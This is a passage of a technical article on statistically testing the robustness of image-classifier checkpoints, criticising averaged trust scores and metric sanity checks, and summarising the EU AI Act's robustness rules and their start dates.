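Conditional robustness has a larger standard error because it leaves out the inputs the model got wrong. An early checkpoint with 25% accuracy has only 250 right answers out of 1,000, which doubles the standard error to 0.029. This is a problem because early checkpoints are often the ones in dispute. But Pejo's CIFAR-10 scores came from 8,000 test photographs, so sampling error is far too small to explain their steep fall.

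Testing both checkpoints on the same inputs makes it possible to detect smaller changes in robustness. Suppose robust accuracy falls from 0.30 to 0.27 on the same 1,000 pictures. If each checkpoint had been tested on a separate set, a difference of 0.03 would be too small to distinguish from chance. But suppose the saved answers show that 50 pictures lost their robustness, 20 gained it, and 930 stayed the same. The unchanged pictures give no evidence about which checkpoint is better, and they no longer add to the error. If the checkpoints were equally robust, each of the 70 changed pictures would be equally likely to have gained or lost robustness, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 50 to 20 would be less than one in 2,000.

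Statisticians call this McNemar's test. A quick version is

z = (lost − gained) / √(lost + gained)

where a value beyond about 2 in either direction is hard to explain by chance. Here it is 30 / √70, or 3.6.

The test is more sensitive because mostly the same pictures are robust at neighbouring checkpoints. If robustness at one checkpoint were unrelated to robustness at the other, about 219 pictures would lose their robustness and 189 would gain it. Then z would be only 1.5, no better than with separate sets of pictures.

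The saved answers also show whether training has weakened answers that used to be robust. Suppose both checkpoints classify the same 240 pictures correctly, and 216 of these are still classified correctly under attack at the first checkpoint but only 90 at the second. The comparison leaves out pictures that only the second checkpoint gets right, so new, fragile answers can't explain the fall.

With many checkpoints, some differences will look real by chance. Twenty checkpoints make 190 pairs, and even if nothing had changed, nine or ten pairs would be expected to differ significantly at the 95% level. It's better to decide in advance which checkpoints to compare. The highest score in a series is also likely to be partly luck. If 20 checkpoints all had a true score of 0.30 and each was tested on a separate set of 1,000 inputs, the best would score about 0.327 on average. A developer who picks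 a checkpoint for its high score should measure it again on fresh inputs.

None of this accounts for chance in the training itself. A convincing fall in one run shows that this particular model became less robust, but the developer has to repeat the run with different random seeds to show that the training method tends to have this effect.

### A combined score can hide a fall

It is tempting to average the scores into one number. Here is what can happen:

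| Checkpoint | Accuracy | Noise stability | Conditional robustness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Later | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The chance that a right answer survives an attack has halved, but the average hasn't moved.

Sánchez Sánchez, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues (2024), in *FederatedTrust*, propose a much broader combined score for federated models, with six "pillars": privacy, robustness, fairness, explainability, accountability and federation (how the server manages the clients and combines their models). Their prototype calculates 20 of the more than 30 metrics they list, converts each to a scale from 0 to 1, and repeatedly takes plain averages to produce a single trust score.

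The prototype's robustness pillar contains four metrics: ordinary accuracy, whether the clients get personalised models, the number of clients, and "certified robustness". Despite its name, the last is an estimate, called CLEVER, of the smallest change to an input that would alter the model's answer. None of the four measures noise stability or accuracy under attack. Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues left out a test with real attacks because there are so many kinds, and suggested that certified robustness could help to fill the gap. But *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* warns that the estimate can come out too high when gradients are misleading. The prototype also calculates it only after training, so it can't show a trend across checkpoints.

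In two of their experiments with handwritten characters, the robustness pillar rose while certified robustness fell by almost three quarters:

| | 50 clients, 25 rounds | 100 clients, 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Certified robustness | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Accuracy | 0.93 | about 0.95 |
| Personalised models | 0 | 0 |
| Number of clients | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Robustness pillar | 0.33 | 0.35 |

(The paper doesn't state the second accuracy, so the table gives the value that the pillar's average implies if the clients again had no personalised models.) The larger federation scored 0.2 higher for size, which outweighed the loss of 0.14 in certified robustness.

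Certified robustness fell in larger federations, but the number of clients, the number of rounds and the noise added for privacy all changed together, so we can't tell from the experiments which of them mattered. Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues suggest that larger federations give attackers more openings to corrupt the training. That seems unlikely to explain the drop, because CLEVER measures how sensitive the finished network is to changes in its input, which the number of potential attackers doesn't directly affect.

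The overall trust score is less sensitive still. With four metrics in the pillar and six pillars in the total, certified robustness has a weight of 1/24. If it dropped from a perfect 1 to 0, the trust score would fall by only about 0.04. When the federation grew from 10 clients to 50, certified robustness fell from 0.48 to 0.19, but improvements in privacy and fairness should have raised the trust score by about 0.10. (The paper gives 0.56 for both experiments, which doesn't fit its own pillar scores unless accountability collapsed.)

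Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that good weights are hard to choose and suggest optimising them for each use. Different weights would help, but any weighted average lets a gain in one score cancel a loss in another. A developer who needs a single pass-or-fail answer can instead set a minimum for each score. If each minimum is 0.5 in the first example, the earlier checkpoint passes and the later one fails.

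### Try the metric on a case with a known answer

A metric can also be wrong by itself. *Meta-Evaluating Stability Measures* (Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover, 2024) tested two metrics for explanations of a model's answers. These explanations typically mark the pixels that mattered most to the answer, and they count as stable if a slight change to the picture barely alters them. MAX-Sensitivity is the largest change in the explanation across several slightly altered pictures, and AVG-Sensitivity is the average change. A score of 0 is perfect for both.

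The first test used a decision tree, a model that reaches its answer through a chain of simple rules, so the true explanation could be worked out exactly. Both metrics gave that explanation the correct score, 0.000. The second test replaced the explanations with random noise and the model's predictions with random numbers. The expected score was 1.0, but the metrics gave 0.011 and 0.010, which are nearly perfect scores for explanations with no content.

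Miró-Nicolau and colleagues blame the metrics' definition, which compares only very similar cases. That explanation is doubtful, because two independent draws of the noise they used differ by about 1.1 per pixel on average, so by the published formula fresh noise should score far above 0.01. The software may have divided the result by the overall size of the picture's pixel values, though this is only a guess. If those values were typically around 130 on a scale from 0 to 255, fresh noise would score about 0.011. Whatever the cause, a developer who hadn't tried the metrics on noise would have taken 0.01 for an excellent result.

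Robustness scores have easy test cases of their own:

| Test case | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Any checkpoint, with no noise and a budget of zero | Noise stability is 100%, and robust accuracy equals accuracy |
| A model that always answers "cat", with ten equally common classes | Noise stability and conditional robustness are 100%, and robust accuracy is 10% |
| A model that picks one of ten labels at random each time | Noise stability is about 10% |
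| A linear classifier that uses all 3,072 inputs equally, with every picture correctly classified and 0.30 from the boundary | Noise stability is 99.87% at σ = 0.1, and robust accuracy is 100% at 1/255 and 0% at 2/255 |

The first case looks trivial, but it catches a common mistake. Many networks use dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. If the developer forgets to turn it off for testing, some answers will change without any noise. The linear classifier checks the attack, because PGD has to find the damaging change at 2/255 and there is none to find at 1/255. (Its pictures need colours away from the ends of the scale, or the attack can't use its full budget.)

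As Miró-Nicolau and colleagues point out, such tests can only rule metrics out. One that passes may still fail on a real network.

### Which checkpoint should a developer keep?

Sometimes one checkpoint is best on every score. More often they conflict, as in this invented example:

| Checkpoint | Accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Middle | 0.86 | 0.22 |
| Late | 0.90 | 0.10 |

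A camera that sorts fruit in a packing plant has to handle dust and poor light, but probably not an attacker. The late checkpoint is the natural choice there unless it is less accurate on dusty or badly lit pictures, which the developer should test directly. Noise stability is useful for diagnosis but a poor basis for the final choice, because a model can also score well by giving the same wrong answer with and without noise.

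A filter for banned images faces people who want it to fail. Suppose a share q of its inputs are attacks, and a mistake on an attacked input costs k times as much as an ordinary mistake. Then

average cost = (1 − q) · (1 − accuracy) + q · k · (1 − robust accuracy)

If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful (k = 1), the late checkpoint causes the least harm when attacks make up less than 25% of inputs, the middle one between 25% and 43%, and the early one above 43%. If a successful attack is ten times as harmful as the other kind of mistake, these thresholds fall to about 3% and 7%.

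The formula treats the share of attacks as fixed, but attackers who find a weakness will use it again. For a security system, it may therefore be safer to set a minimum robust accuracy and take the most accurate checkpoint that meets it. If none does, the developer needs a different training method. With adversarial training, early stopping already selects for robust accuracy.

Li and colleagues found that their ranking of fine-tuning methods depended on the test. They recommend considering attacks and unfamiliar data separately when designing fine-tuning methods.

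### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act also distinguishes faults from attacks. Its robustness rules, given in full on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or as safety components in certain products. These systems must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle".

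Paragraph 4 requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. If a system goes on learning after release, its developers must also limit the risk that biased outputs feed back into later training. Paragraph 5 covers attempts to exploit a system's weaknesses, including through adversarial examples and corrupted training data. A noise score alone is therefore weak evidence that a system meets paragraph 5, and the same is true of a PGD score for paragraph 4.

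Article 15 of the EU AI Act doesn't set a minimum score, noise level or attack budget, but it calls on the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and ways of measuring robustness. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a guide for engineers, notes that the Act doesn't clearly define the three terms in the guide's title. How much a score may change before performance stops being consistent is also open to interpretation. But a single test from before release could hardly show that a model still performs consistently after an update, so repeating the same tests after every update seems a sensible precaution.

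These duties don't apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline last updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products covered by Annex I. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to set these dates, and says that late technical standards had made compliance more burdensome than expected. By October 2026, only one official standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared. The others were still in development, so for now developers have to choose their own robustness tests.
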